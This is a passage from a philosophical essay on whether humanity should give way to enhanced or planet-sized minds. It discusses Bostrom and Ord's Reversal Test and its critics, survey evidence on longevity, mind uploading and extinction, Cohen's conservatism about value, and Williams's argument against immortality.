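| 82 doublings, to the mass of the Earth | 82% | 41% |

The chances in the last column are half as large because a mind can overshoot the best size and still be better off than we are. Different assumptions would give different figures. But even under these assumptions, which make the first doubling very likely to be an improvement, a planet-sized mind has close to a 50% chance of being worse off than we are.

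Taking small steps and applying the Reversal Test again at each one would not by itself avoid the problem, because a long series of steps can have poor odds even when each step has good ones. At each step, it would be a coincidence if minds had just reached the best size, but the small chance that they have adds up over the series. Small steps help mainly by letting people see how the last one turned out, and once people have that evidence, they no longer need to rely much on the test.

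Bostrom and Ord do imagine a long series of disasters, each with a new poison, a new therapy and an eventual recovery, which leaves people far more intelligent than we are. They ask whether people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison at any point in the series. It is hard to name such a point, which gives the argument some force. But at each step we compare a stage only with its neighbours, so we never count a loss too small to matter at any one step. The gradual weakening of a person's psychological links over 82 doublings would be such a loss.

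Our confidence about the first disaster also comes from knowing what brain damage does to people. We know nothing comparable about a mind the size of the Moon that has lost a little of its intelligence. Such a mind might be able to judge the loss, but we can't know in advance what it would conclude.

### Who has to justify what

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann rejects the whole approach. He accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice, in which we must either believe that human capacities are already ideal or support enhancement. This is not quite fair, because their test also lets a person oppose enhancement by appealing to its costs or risks. His more serious objection is to treating a human being as a collection of quantities that engineers could improve one at a time.

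A four-legged table shows how the Reversal Test can go wrong. Lengthening or shortening one leg makes the table wobble, so each leg is at its best length given the others, and anyone who objects to changing one has a good explanation. But the table may still be too low, and lengthening all four legs might improve it. Similarly, it might be bad for creatures like us to have more or less of any one capacity, even if a different combination would be better. Transhumanists would then have to say what happens to the rest of a person when they raise her intelligence, and their opponents could not defend the human pattern merely by defending each part of it. In a planet-sized mind, nearly everything would change at once, including its body, speed, lifespan and perhaps whether it had any company, so it isn't clear what the opposite change would be.

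Nordmann also complains that the test reverses the burden of proof. He says people who want action on global warming have to show that the threat is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord expect people who decline to prepare for a speculative future to justify themselves. He compares this to creationists who expect biologists to provide absolute proof of evolution. The comparison seems unfair. The test applies only to people who have already judged that a change would be bad, and it is reasonable to ask them why. Those who propose the change still have to give some reason for it first, as Philosophical Disquisitions explains. One of Nordmann's examples of undue speculation was Bostrom's advice to consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, which few people would now call premature.

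The philosopher Steve Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that the test needs some modification and is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. He also holds that they have missed one way of meeting the burden of proof and should describe that burden more clearly. If someone fails to meet it because she cannot say why the present level of intelligence is best, that gives us reason to suspect her of bias, but it does not prove that a higher level would be good. A person may dislike the idea of planet-sized minds purely out of habit and still be right that they would be bad.

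Opponents of enhancement can also accuse its supporters of being biased towards the new, as Bostrom and Ord anticipated. Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that status quo bias is at most one of many influences on attitudes to new technology, and perhaps not an important cause of irrational decisions. He calls the various sources of unwarranted optimism "progress bias", thinks they may be just as strong, and proposes a test for them too. One simple check is to ask a person who favours every doubling what would persuade her to stop. If she can't think of anything, she may simply like the idea of bigger minds. Bostrom would have an answer, since he believes that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

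Suppose instead that we were already a planet-sized mind, and someone offered to break us up into eight billion people who would forget most of what we knew and die within a century or so. We would probably refuse. But the electricity customers in California mostly preferred whichever service they had, and humans and posthumans might likewise prefer the kind of life they have, even if neither kind were better. If so, neither our preference for a human world nor a posthuman's preference for a posthuman one is good evidence of which is better.

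Our attachment to the human world might still be a reason for us to keep it. Xiao and colleagues describe a small German town that had to move to make way for a mine. The authorities offered to build a new town at public expense and gave the residents several plans to choose from. The residents chose a layout much like the old one, which had grown up over centuries and was unlikely to suit modern life. Xiao and colleagues attribute this choice to status quo bias, but the residents may have known that other plans were more efficient and still wanted their own town back.

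## What surveys and experiments show about the intuition

Pollsters have rarely, if ever, asked the public about planet-sized minds, but they have asked about parts of the idea, such as living far past 100, moving a mind into a computer, the end of the human species and the arrival of superhuman AI. From the answers we can tell roughly how common the anti-transhumanist intuition is, but much less about what causes it.

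### How long people want to live

In October 2005, pollsters telephoned 1,000 American adults for ABC News and USA Today and asked how long they would like to live. According to ABC News' *Poll*, the average answer was 87, nine years above life expectancy at the time. When asked whether they would want to live to 120 if medical breakthroughs made it possible, 41 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no. Men were almost evenly split, but women said no by 60 per cent to 33.

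The poll did not specify that the extra years would be healthy, and nearly two-thirds of people doubted that they could enjoy life at 100. Of those who thought a good quality of life at that age very likely, 56 per cent wanted to reach it, compared with 17 per cent of those who thought it unlikely. Much of the resistance to long life therefore seems to be a fear of decrepitude, which transhumanists share. But 44 per cent of those who thought a good quality of life very likely still did not say they wanted to live to 100.

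Bostrom points out that only 27 per cent of people in the same survey said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64 per cent later said it would be worth dieting, exercising and avoiding cigarettes, alcohol and stress to get there. He suspects that people treated the first question as a mind game and tried to sound at peace with their mortality, but saw the second as a practical choice. The gap may also have arisen because people were told to answer the first question according to their own expectations of old age, whereas the second described habits that most of us associate with staying well. Either way, changing the wording moved the answer by 37 points, so neither figure is a good measure of how long people want to live. Bostrom guesses that most people would accept a pill that really kept them young and healthy, but nobody can test that yet.

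When the Pew Research Center asked American adults a similar question in 2013, 56 per cent said they would refuse treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, but 68 per cent thought most other people would accept them. Either people were wrong about each other or some were understating their own interest, as Bostrom would expect. They may also think they are wiser than other people. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of Americans trusted themselves to use technology responsibly, but only 57 per cent trusted individual people in general.

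People say they want to live longer when they are promised good health, but only up to a point. Fight Aging!'s *A Failure of the Imagination when it comes to Human Longevity* (2018), a post on a blog that campaigns for longer lives, describes a study in which people guaranteed perfect health chose a lifespan close to the longest on record. If illness had been their only worry, they would have had no reason to stop there. They may have been unable to picture a longer life, or they may have believed that a human life has a proper length, and their choice fits either explanation.

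### Moving a mind into a computer

For *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) asked 952 people in the United States and Finland to read a short story about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell to a computer. His body then goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants judged how immoral or irresponsible he had been and whether his actions should be illegal.

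In all four of their studies, people who cared a lot about purity and decency condemned the scientist more, and science-fiction fans condemned him less. Two of the studies also measured how easily people are disgusted by sexual matters, such as overhearing strangers having sex, and the more easily disgusted people condemned him more. Sensitivity to germs made no difference. Michael Laakasuo, who led the research, says in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that his group keeps finding the link with sexual disgust but cannot explain it.

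This evidence has limits. When the researchers asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, the average answers ran from 2.7 to 2.9 on a scale of 1 to 7, so most people were not revolted. The traits they measured accounted for about a third of the differences in opinion in one Finnish sample and only 9 per cent in another. These results are also correlations, so they cannot show that disgust causes the disapproval.

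In the researchers' true experiments, it made no detectable difference whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, or whether the scientist's heart stopped along with his brain. Only about 40 people read each version in the first of these experiments, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up.

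If so, the objection has little to do with greater capacities, since the scientist in the story doesn't become more intelligent. Research on cognitive enhancement supports this. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* found that interest in science fiction again went with acceptance, but that concern for purity did not help predict people's attitudes after controlling for their other traits. Some people may be repelled by leaving the body but not object to a larger mind.

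A later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), used a similar story with 1,007 native English speakers. On a seven-point scale of approval, where 4 is neutral, people who believed in an afterlife averaged 3.91, those who were unsure 4.21 and non-believers 4.58. People who felt that their existence mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved slightly less. The analysis was exploratory, and about two-thirds of the sample were atheists or agnostics, but the averages suggest that people are closer to neutral than strongly opposed.

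### Human extinction and a very good future

A future of planet-sized minds might have no humans in it, so it also matters how people judge human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who said the second and third found extinction uniquely bad, presumably because it would destroy the whole future as well as kill everyone alive.

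Some participants read only the outcomes. Others also read either a reminder to consider the long-term consequences or a description of a wonderful future that would follow if humanity survived.

| Sample | Bare outcomes | Reminder about the long term | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |

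*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order*

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, we can be fairly confident that the descriptions caused the differences. It is less clear which part of the description caused them, because readers of the version with the wonderful future also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the bare version left out.

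People can care a great deal about the distant future when someone draws their attention to it. But the future in this experiment is a human one, without war, crime or depression. Schubert and colleagues did not test a version in which the happy inhabitants were posthumans, which would be needed to measure the anti-transhumanist intuition. If the British figure fell from 77 per cent to 40 in that version, we would know roughly how much of the appeal depended on the inhabitants being human. The researchers also asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, barely above neutral. People who are unmoved by the creation of one happy human may not see much point in filling a planet with happy minds of any kind.

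Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked three fairly small online samples, two American and one Chinese, whether human extinction within the next century would be good or bad. Between 66 and 70 per cent said it would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Most imagined a violent catastrophe, although on average they thought even a painless extinction would be bad. Successors who continued our science and music would preserve some of that progress, so we can't infer from these answers what people would think of a peaceful handover to them.

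### Polls about superhuman AI

Recent polls on AI are more directly relevant. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint in developing advanced AI. When asked about possible benefits of superhuman AI, 58 per cent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, and 22 per cent called it a bad one. For expanding human capabilities and consciousness, the figures were 53 and 23 per cent. More than half of Americans seem to like these two main transhumanist aims when they are presented as benefits.

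Curing diseases scored 83 per cent, 25 points higher, perhaps because people are keener to abolish illness than ageing and death. However, the pollsters listed curing diseases as a benefit of AI that only matches human experts, so people may instead have been more comfortable with the weaker technology.

On the other side, 61 per cent thought that a transformation of human society and values would be a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent said the same of possible human extinction. Another 23 per cent called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some of them may have thought the risk far-fetched, but others probably misunderstood the wording, which is a reason to be cautious about all of these figures.

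Other polls measure what people expect or fear. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 per cent of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. YouGov found that 41 per cent of 2,177 adults were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would do so. Neither poll asked how people would feel about being succeeded. A person could give either answer and still welcome wise and happy successors, or think extinction very unlikely and hate the idea of being succeeded.

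### Telling the causes apart

People might dislike the idea of a posthuman future for several reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | If it is the main one, the intuition should weaken when… |
|---|---|
| Status quo bias | people imagine that posthumans already exist and the proposal is to turn them into humans |
| Disgust | the description leaves out brains, bodies and machinery |
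| Fear of inequality | everyone can have the change free of charge |
| Religious belief | the people answering are not religious |
| Distrust of those promoting it | someone they trust is in charge |
| Doubt that such minds would feel anything | evidence convinces people that they would |
| A considered value judgement | none of these things happens to change people's minds |

Religion is the only one of these that a survey can check by comparing groups, and even then believers and non-believers differ in other ways. To test the rest, researchers would have to change one thing and keep everything else the same. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. Participants watched videos designed to persuade them either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who came to believe in robot minds expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants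 with robot staff and were more interested in a robot companion, even though they also saw such robots as a greater threat to what makes humans special. Doubt about consciousness may similarly explain some of the hostility to planet-sized minds, since people told to assume that the minds are happy may not quite believe it. But findings about robot staff and companions may not apply to successors to the human race.

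The evidence on the other causes is weaker. Religious Americans in the first uploading study condemned the scientist more, but in Finland the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for moral values. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* reports that 55 per cent of the Muslim students surveyed rejected using genetic tests to choose among embryos, and about 20 per cent accepted it. One student said that Allah had made each of us for a reason. Another would accept the technology unless it conflicted with Islam, so the same faith can support different answers.

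Most of the Americans Pew surveyed expected that only the wealthy would get treatments for ageing. That may be why some of them would refuse treatment, or they may have disliked the idea anyway and found inequality an easy complaint. It is also unclear whether distrust makes people reluctant. Only 22 per cent of YouGov's respondents trusted politicians to use technology responsibly, but YouGov did not ask whether better politicians would make them more willing to change. The experiments with mugs and investments show that people tend to favour what they have, but those experiments weren't about posthumans.

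Separating what people want for themselves from what they think of a world in which others choose differently would also help. Respondents to a Japanese survey, *A Cross-Sectional Study of Attitudes toward Willingness to Use Enhancement Technologies*, were mostly cautious about using enhancements themselves, but they didn't mind if other people did and saw no need for a ban. The enhancements were modest, such as training in a brain scanner to concentrate better before an exam. If the same people objected to a planet full of posthumans, their own reluctance to take part wouldn't fully explain the objection.

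### What a bad source does to a judgement

Suppose researchers did show that the intuition comes mostly from disgust. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but its ringing doesn't show that the house is safe. We can put this in numbers. Say we begin by thinking it equally likely that a posthuman future would be a loss or that it would not. If people would feel the intuition 80 per cent of the time when such a future really was a loss, and 40 per cent of the time when it was not, then their feeling it raises the chance of a loss to

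0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3.

If we then learn that their disgust would produce the feeling 80 per cent of the time whether the future was good or bad, the chance that it would be bad goes back to one half. It does not fall below that, because the discovery only removes a reason for thinking the future bad and does not show that it would be good.

A correlation alone also doesn't show that a source is unreliable. Sexual disgust probably evolved to steer people away from unsuitable mates, so it is unlikely to be a good guide to moral questions about computers. Concern for purity is harder to dismiss. Someone who condemns uploading because they think the human body deserves respect is applying a moral belief, and we could call this a bias only if we already had reason to think the belief was mistaken.

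Supporters' views may also be biased. Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who were more anxious about death approved more of uploading, although the link weakened after controlling for sexual disgust. Fear of death could easily make someone too optimistic about a way to escape it, so critics who are called squeamish can raise that fear in reply. Science-fiction fans may have thought harder about uploading than other people, or may just have grown used to it.

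We can learn little from averages about why a particular person objects, but she can try some of the tests on herself. She can imagine that the change is free to everyone, that people she trusts are in charge, and that the minds are certainly conscious. She can also imagine that posthumans came first. If she still thinks the disappearance of the human world would be a loss, she may have found something she values. She would then need to say what it is and whether it gives others a reason to keep that world.

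## Whether favouring what already exists is a mistake

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist who firmly opposed the British Conservative Party, argues in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He began to write a defence of keeping valuable things when someone proposed that his college, All Souls, accept money from outside, as Michael Otsuka explains in his *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's essays. If this existing-value conservatism is right, the German residents who asked for their old layout back may have chosen well, even if another layout would have worked better. Similarly, a person could admit that planet-sized minds would be better than we are and still have a good reason to keep humanity.

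### The fine statue

Suppose a sculptor could make a somewhat finer statue only by destroying a fine one that already exists. Cohen thinks that anyone who happily agrees to this treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", like a jug we throw out when we find a bigger one. Caring about the statue is different from caring about how much beauty the world contains. You can't decide to *cherish* a painting only until something better comes along, though you can decide to value it that way.

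Cohen describes two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it, and adds a third idea:

- *Particular valuing:* we value something as the particular valuable thing that it is, as people value Michelangelo's *David*.
- *Personal valuing:* we value something because of its relation to us, as a woman may keep her wedding dress when she could afford a much better one.
- *Accepting the given:* we take some things as they come, and don't try to shape everything to our purposes.

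*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013), the source of the *David* and dress examples, points out that Cohen had human nature in mind as well as art. When he considered whether we should use genetic manipulation to get rid of envy, he said he would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they help to make humans "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". A second reason to keep human beings as they are is that "they are us". To illustrate the third idea, Cohen imagined a man replacing his flesh bit by bit with perfect artificial parts, including parts of his brain, and called the scene "ghastly". Anyone who became a planet-sized mind would presumably have to do much the same.

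Cohen's view lets someone defend human nature without claiming it is ideal. Opponents of enhancement often struggle to explain why traits that evolution produced blindly deserve special respect. Cohen can say that if we had evolved a different nature, that one would have been worth keeping instead.

### An answer to the charge of bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) uses the term more neutrally, to mean a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. He argues from Cohen's principle that this tendency is sometimes "fully rational". In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to kill Job's children, and later gives Job ten more. However wonderful the new children are, Job has reason to wish the first ones had lived.

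The mere fact that something is the status quo doesn't seem to be reason enough to keep it. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, without any cost or confusion. Many people would see no reason to refuse, presumably because driving on the left has no value of its own.

Cohen's principle also suggests an answer to the Reversal Test. People can oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence without claiming that its present level is best, because a change in either direction would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present way of life. Nebel calls this only a "partial rescue", since the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the damage. For small changes they probably would. In Bostrom and Ord's story of the poisoned water supply, recovery would disrupt a way of life people had led for many years, but hardly anyone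 would keep the poison to preserve that way of life.

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* calls Cohen's view a "direct theoretical embodiment" of status quo bias. This criticism has some merit, since the mug experiment suggests that people favour what they have even when they have little reason to. Our reluctance to destroy the statue is therefore weaker evidence for Cohen's view than it first appears. But it is much harder to believe that Job is making the same mistake as the students who kept their mugs.

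Nebel himself warns that status quo bias may lead us to give Cohen's principle too much weight. He adds that the principle gives us no reason to preserve injustice or harm, which he thinks usually matter more than keeping valuable things. The human world contains a great deal of both, which counts against keeping it as it is.

### Three versions of the reason to conserve

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three views that people might hold when they agree with Cohen about the statue.

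| Version | What we have reason to preserve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existential (Cohen) | Anything that exists and is valuable for its own sake | It covers too much, including passing pleasures |
| Attitudinal (the philosopher Samuel Scheffler) | Things that are worth valuing and that we do value | It leaves out valuable things that nobody knows about |
| Object-affecting (Nebel) | Things worth caring about for their own sake, when survival is good for them | It is unclear what can be good or bad for anything other than people and animals |

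A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but you would have no reason to keep it if you could exchange it for a slightly more pleasant one. Cohen's version also has trouble with restoring things. Suppose All Souls became a Christian rock label. Cohen's principle would give us some reason to keep the label, if it had any value of its own, but no reason to bring the old college back. The principle supports keeping humanity today, but if posthumans had replaced us last week, it would support keeping the posthumans.

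Scheffler's version can explain why people might want the old college back, because they would still be attached to it. But it makes humanity's protection depend on whether people keep valuing it. If each generation cared a little less about staying human, the reason to stay human might eventually disappear. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also bases the reason to conserve on attachment. He argues that breaking an attachment is painful, so we have reason to favour a thing that someone is attached to over one that nobody is. At present, this favours humanity very strongly over minds that don't exist yet, but it gives little reason to oppose a change slow enough for people's attachments to change with it.

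Nebel's own version is most convincing for individual people. A person is worth caring about for her own sake. Dying early is usually bad for her, and creating somebody else doesn't make up for that. Nebel also accepts the common view that it can't be better for someone to come into existence than never to exist. Concern for a possible planet-sized mind's own good therefore gives us no reason to create it.

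Nebel's version protects humanity as a whole only if things can go well or badly for a species, apart from how they go for its members. He is inclined to think that things can go well or badly for ecosystems, friendships and sculptures, but he doesn't insist on it. Even if the same is true of humanity, growing might be better for it than staying the same, as it is for a child.

### Whether the old thing is simply worth more

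Cohen's main opponents are consequentialists, who believe we should do whatever has the best results overall. They can reply that the original statue is worth more than it looks. Chappell (2008), in *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, reports a suggestion of this kind from a workshop Cohen attended. If it is reasonable to prefer the original statue, something about it must justify the preference, such as its existence or its connection with us. That feature may give it extra value, in which case we keep it because it is the more valuable of the two.

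Chappell thinks Cohen could resist this, because Cohen's claim was about how we should respond to value, not how much of it there is. Someone choosing between a Tintoretto and a slightly better Picasso might happily take the Picasso, but would find it harder to give up the Tintoretto if they already had it.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) develops the consequentialist reply further. The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is plausibly worth more than an ordinary pen because of its history, and an old building may likewise be worth more than a better-designed replacement. If so, many of Cohen's examples are no problem for consequentialists. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also concludes that our judgements about Cohen's cases don't favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value, but it adds a new case that does, at least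 for readers who share his attitude.

Even so, Sass thinks that we sometimes have more reason to preserve a thing than we would have had to create it. Suppose a town could knock down its cathedral to build a theme park. This seems wrong, even though the theme park would bring jobs and entertain the children. But if the town had never had a cathedral, it might reasonably build the theme park first, even if a new cathedral would in time become just as historic. Sass illustrates the pattern with invented weights:

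| | Reason to create it | Reason to keep it once it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 90 | 98 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

The theme park scores higher on an empty site, by 95 to 90, but where the cathedral already stands, keeping it scores higher, by 98 to 95. Sass suggests this is because demolishing the cathedral would show disrespect for the town's heritage, while not building one would not. By the same reasoning, we might have more reason to fill an empty Earth with planet-sized minds than with humans, but more reason to keep the humans who are already here than to replace them.

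It is less clear that this reason applies to everyone. Chappell points out that we feel no urge to protect valuable things that are too far away ever to affect us. If God replaced them with something better, we would have little to regret. But it seems repugnant to release a "beneficial mutation virus" into an untouched Antarctic lake to make its organisms more interesting. Perhaps what matters is some connection with us, even if it is only that we would be making the change. Humanity could hardly be more closely connected with us, so we would have a reason to keep it, but a distant alien might not. Chappell also mentions that the utilitarian Peter Singer doubts these intuitions show anything more than human bias.

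The two sides may largely agree in practice. A consequentialist who values humanity's history will want to keep humanity unless the replacement is considerably better, and so will Cohen. They disagree about why, and about whether there would be anything to regret if something better did replace humanity.

### Improving people without replacing them

Pugh and colleagues develop two arguments against enhancement from Cohen's brief remarks. One is that human nature has particular value because it is the nature that actually exists. The other is that it has personal value for us because it came out of our shared history. They prefer these arguments to the usual objections, which often depend on religious ideas or on the claim that enhancement is unnatural. But they don't think either argument rules out enhancement in general.

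Some enhancements preserve valuable things. Pugh and colleagues imagine Edward, whose father has died at 72 with many regrets. Edward takes drugs that stop him ageing and give him 30 more years. The drugs preserve an existing person, along with the memory, hearing and strength he would otherwise have lost. Cohen's view therefore supports one of the main transhumanist aims, and even seems to favour longer lives for existing people over creating new generations. Pugh and colleagues also imagine Charles, who takes a drug to reduce the envy that is ruining his marriage. Even if his envy is worth something to him as part of who he is, his marriage is worth far more.

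Improving a thing is also different from replacing it. An adulterer replaces someone he should have cherished, but parents who help their child improve are not being disloyal to her. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly as it is. The college lost nothing important when its fellows moved from quills to typewriters and then to computers, but turning the chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. Pugh and colleagues call changes "organic" if they respect what already exists, which seems to depend on continuity of form and function and on not breaking with the thing's history. They admit the notion is hard to define. A change can be slow without being organic, since a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be out of place however slowly the builders worked.

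Modest increases in intelligence look organic by this standard. Average IQ scores rose for generations, and few people regret it. The man who replaces his flesh with artificial parts probably fails the standard, and a planet-sized mind would have even less continuity of form with us. But what counts as a break with history depends on the changes people have already been through. After ten changes, they might find the eleventh quite natural, and we can't tell in advance whether they would be right.

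Whether Cohen's view counts against becoming posthuman also depends on what we are trying to keep. If we want to keep each existing person, we have reason not to kill anyone or change them so much that they don't survive. But that reason doesn't count against changes people survive, or against Brennan's plan, in which each generation has slightly enhanced children. Nobody in that plan loses their life or their identity, although ordinary humans eventually disappear.

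To object to that disappearance, someone has to value humanity as a kind. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers think humanity itself is worth conserving. But Pugh and colleagues point out that particular humans exist now, while future humans do not. Cohen did extend his principle to future things, but only to those that will exist whichever option we choose, as Bader (2013) explains in a review of Cohen's collected essays, *Finding Oneself in the Other*. This excludes children who will be born only if we reject enhancement. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider another defence of the kind, that we may be partial to human nature because it is ours, as we are to our families. This defence doesn't require human nature to have any value in itself, but it gives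 no reason to anyone who isn't human.

A third possibility is that we value human history, which already includes the growth of language, writing and medicine, so halting that development would not preserve what we value. Planet-sized minds might continue this history if they developed gradually from us and still cared about where they came from. If someone built them from scratch while humanity died out, the break would be much greater.

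Planet-sized minds may also not need to replace anything. The sculptor would face no dilemma if he had more marble, and Cohen's argument is no objection to building such minds elsewhere while humans carry on as before. Henson's original proposal was to use Jupiter. But Nebel thinks we have reason to preserve untouched planets, even if more beautiful ones could take their place. If he is right, we also have some reason to leave Jupiter alone, though presumably a much weaker one than our reason to keep humanity.

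### How much better a replacement would have to be

Cohen never says how strong the reason to conserve is. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen tells readers not to expect an answer. Cohen does say that justice always outweighs this reason. Pugh and colleagues point out that this could favour enhancement, because Cohen also thought it unjust for people to be worse off through sheer bad luck, and being born with fewer talents than others is a matter of luck.

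Bader states Cohen's condition as a formula. If the existing thing has value x, its replacement has value y, and Δ(x) is the extra weight we give to the existing thing because it exists, we should replace it only when

y − x > Δ(x).

We can combine this with the earlier calculation about brain size. Suppose the first doubling of a brain makes a life better by b, and that the extra weight given to what already exists is 5b. If every later doubling also adds b, a brain six doublings larger than ours is good enough to justify the exchange, and the gain from one with the mass of the Earth exceeds the extra weight by 77b. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 2b, so no brain would be good enough, whatever its size. The reason to conserve could therefore be decisive if the benefits of greater size shrink quickly, and make almost no difference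 if they don't.

The formula has an odd implication for gradual change. If every doubling adds b and counts as a replacement, each step falls short of the required 5b, so we should refuse them all. Yet we should accept a single leap of 82 doublings, even though small steps are safer in most other respects. Someone who accepts Cohen's view can avoid this result by treating small steps as improvements to the same thing, but then the view gives no reason to object to them.

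Bader describes a related problem. Suppose humanity is worth 100, and anything that exists gets an extra value of 20. We could replace humanity with successors worth 115 or with others worth 130. Only the second group is good enough, so we should choose it or leave things alone. But if someone creates the first group by mistake, it gets the extra value too, because it now exists. The second group is only 15 better, so we should then keep the first. Bader concludes that giving existing things extra value is probably the wrong way to express Cohen's idea. He thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status we should respect, but we would still have to decide how large a benefit could justify overriding that status.

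The same protection would apply to posthumans once they existed, so planet-sized minds would have as much reason as we do to refuse to be replaced. Chappell suspects that Cohen would not even object if time travellers changed the past so that something better had existed from the start. Cohen's argument therefore can't show that a human world is better than a posthuman one. People who rely on it can want to keep humanity without thinking less of planet-sized minds.

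## Whether death gives life its value

Many critics of transhumanism think that mortal lives are better than deathless ones. They believe that life is precious because it ends, and that a mind that lived for ages would have lost something no amount of intelligence could make up for. A person can want to keep humanity simply because it exists without sharing this view.

People can mean quite different things when they say that death gives life its value. These versions differ in what they imply for a woman who could live 1,000 healthy years and would then certainly die.

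| Claim | What it implies about her 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| Death is good for the person who dies | She would be putting off something good |
| An endless life would eventually turn bad | Nothing, unless hers turned bad within 1,000 years |
| Without mortality, nothing could matter to us | Nothing, because she is still mortal |

Only the last is a full *constitutive claim*. On this view, mortality is part of what it is for things to have value for us, not just something that accompanies that value. Similarly, having fourteen lines is part of what it is to be a sonnet, while being about love is just common among sonnets.

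Hardly anyone believes that death is generally good for the person who dies. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Life Is Good* describes death as a tragedy when it cuts off someone's capacity for a meaningful life, though an early death may not be bad for a person in horrible pain. In First Things' *L’Chaim and Its Limits*, adapted from a 2000 lecture in Jerusalem, Leon Kass goes further than most in praising mortality, calling it a blessing for every individual. He values the built-in limit on a full human life, but he denies that there is virtue in any particular death and admits to a strong wish that no more of his loved ones should die.

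### The woman who was 342

In his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case", the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that an endless life would turn bad. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. She has been 42 for three centuries and no longer finds joy in anything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams did not think death was harmless. Many of our desires assume that we will be alive, such as the desire not to have toothache tomorrow. Others, which he called categorical desires, give us a reason to stay alive. A woman who badly wants to finish a novel or see her children grow up has desires of this kind, and death is a misfortune for her because it would frustrate them. His argument against living for ever runs roughly as follows:

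1. I have reason to want an endless life only if the person living it is me, and only if that life is suitably related to what I care about now.
2. If my character stays much the same, then sooner or later everything that could matter to someone like me will have happened. I will run out of categorical desires and be bored.
3. If my character and desires keep changing, I may never be bored, but the later life will have too little to do with what I care about now.
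4. So I have no good reason to want an endless life.

Elina had lived for only 342 years, not forever. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's objection that Williams's argument may not be about immortality. It seems to be about outliving one's reasons to live, which can happen to an unlucky person at 60, and it gives no one a reason to die before that happens.

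### Pleasures that come round again

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. We may want some pleasures only once. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he has overcome his fear of heights may have no wish to climb it again. But people go on enjoying food, sex and music after hundreds of repetitions. According to the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer's condition is that we space these pleasures out suitably, since few people want the same dinner every night.

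Whether spacing is enough depends on how fully a pleasure recovers. Suppose a piece of music regains all its freshness after ten years. A listener with 3,650 favourites could then hear one a day for ever and never tire of any of them. But suppose each hearing permanently removes 1 per cent of the remaining pleasure. After 5,000 years she would have heard each piece 500 times, and less than 1 per cent of the original pleasure would be left. In an 80-year life, she would hear each piece only eight times and might never notice the loss. So we can't tell from experience which pattern is right. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) similarly finds that neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims.

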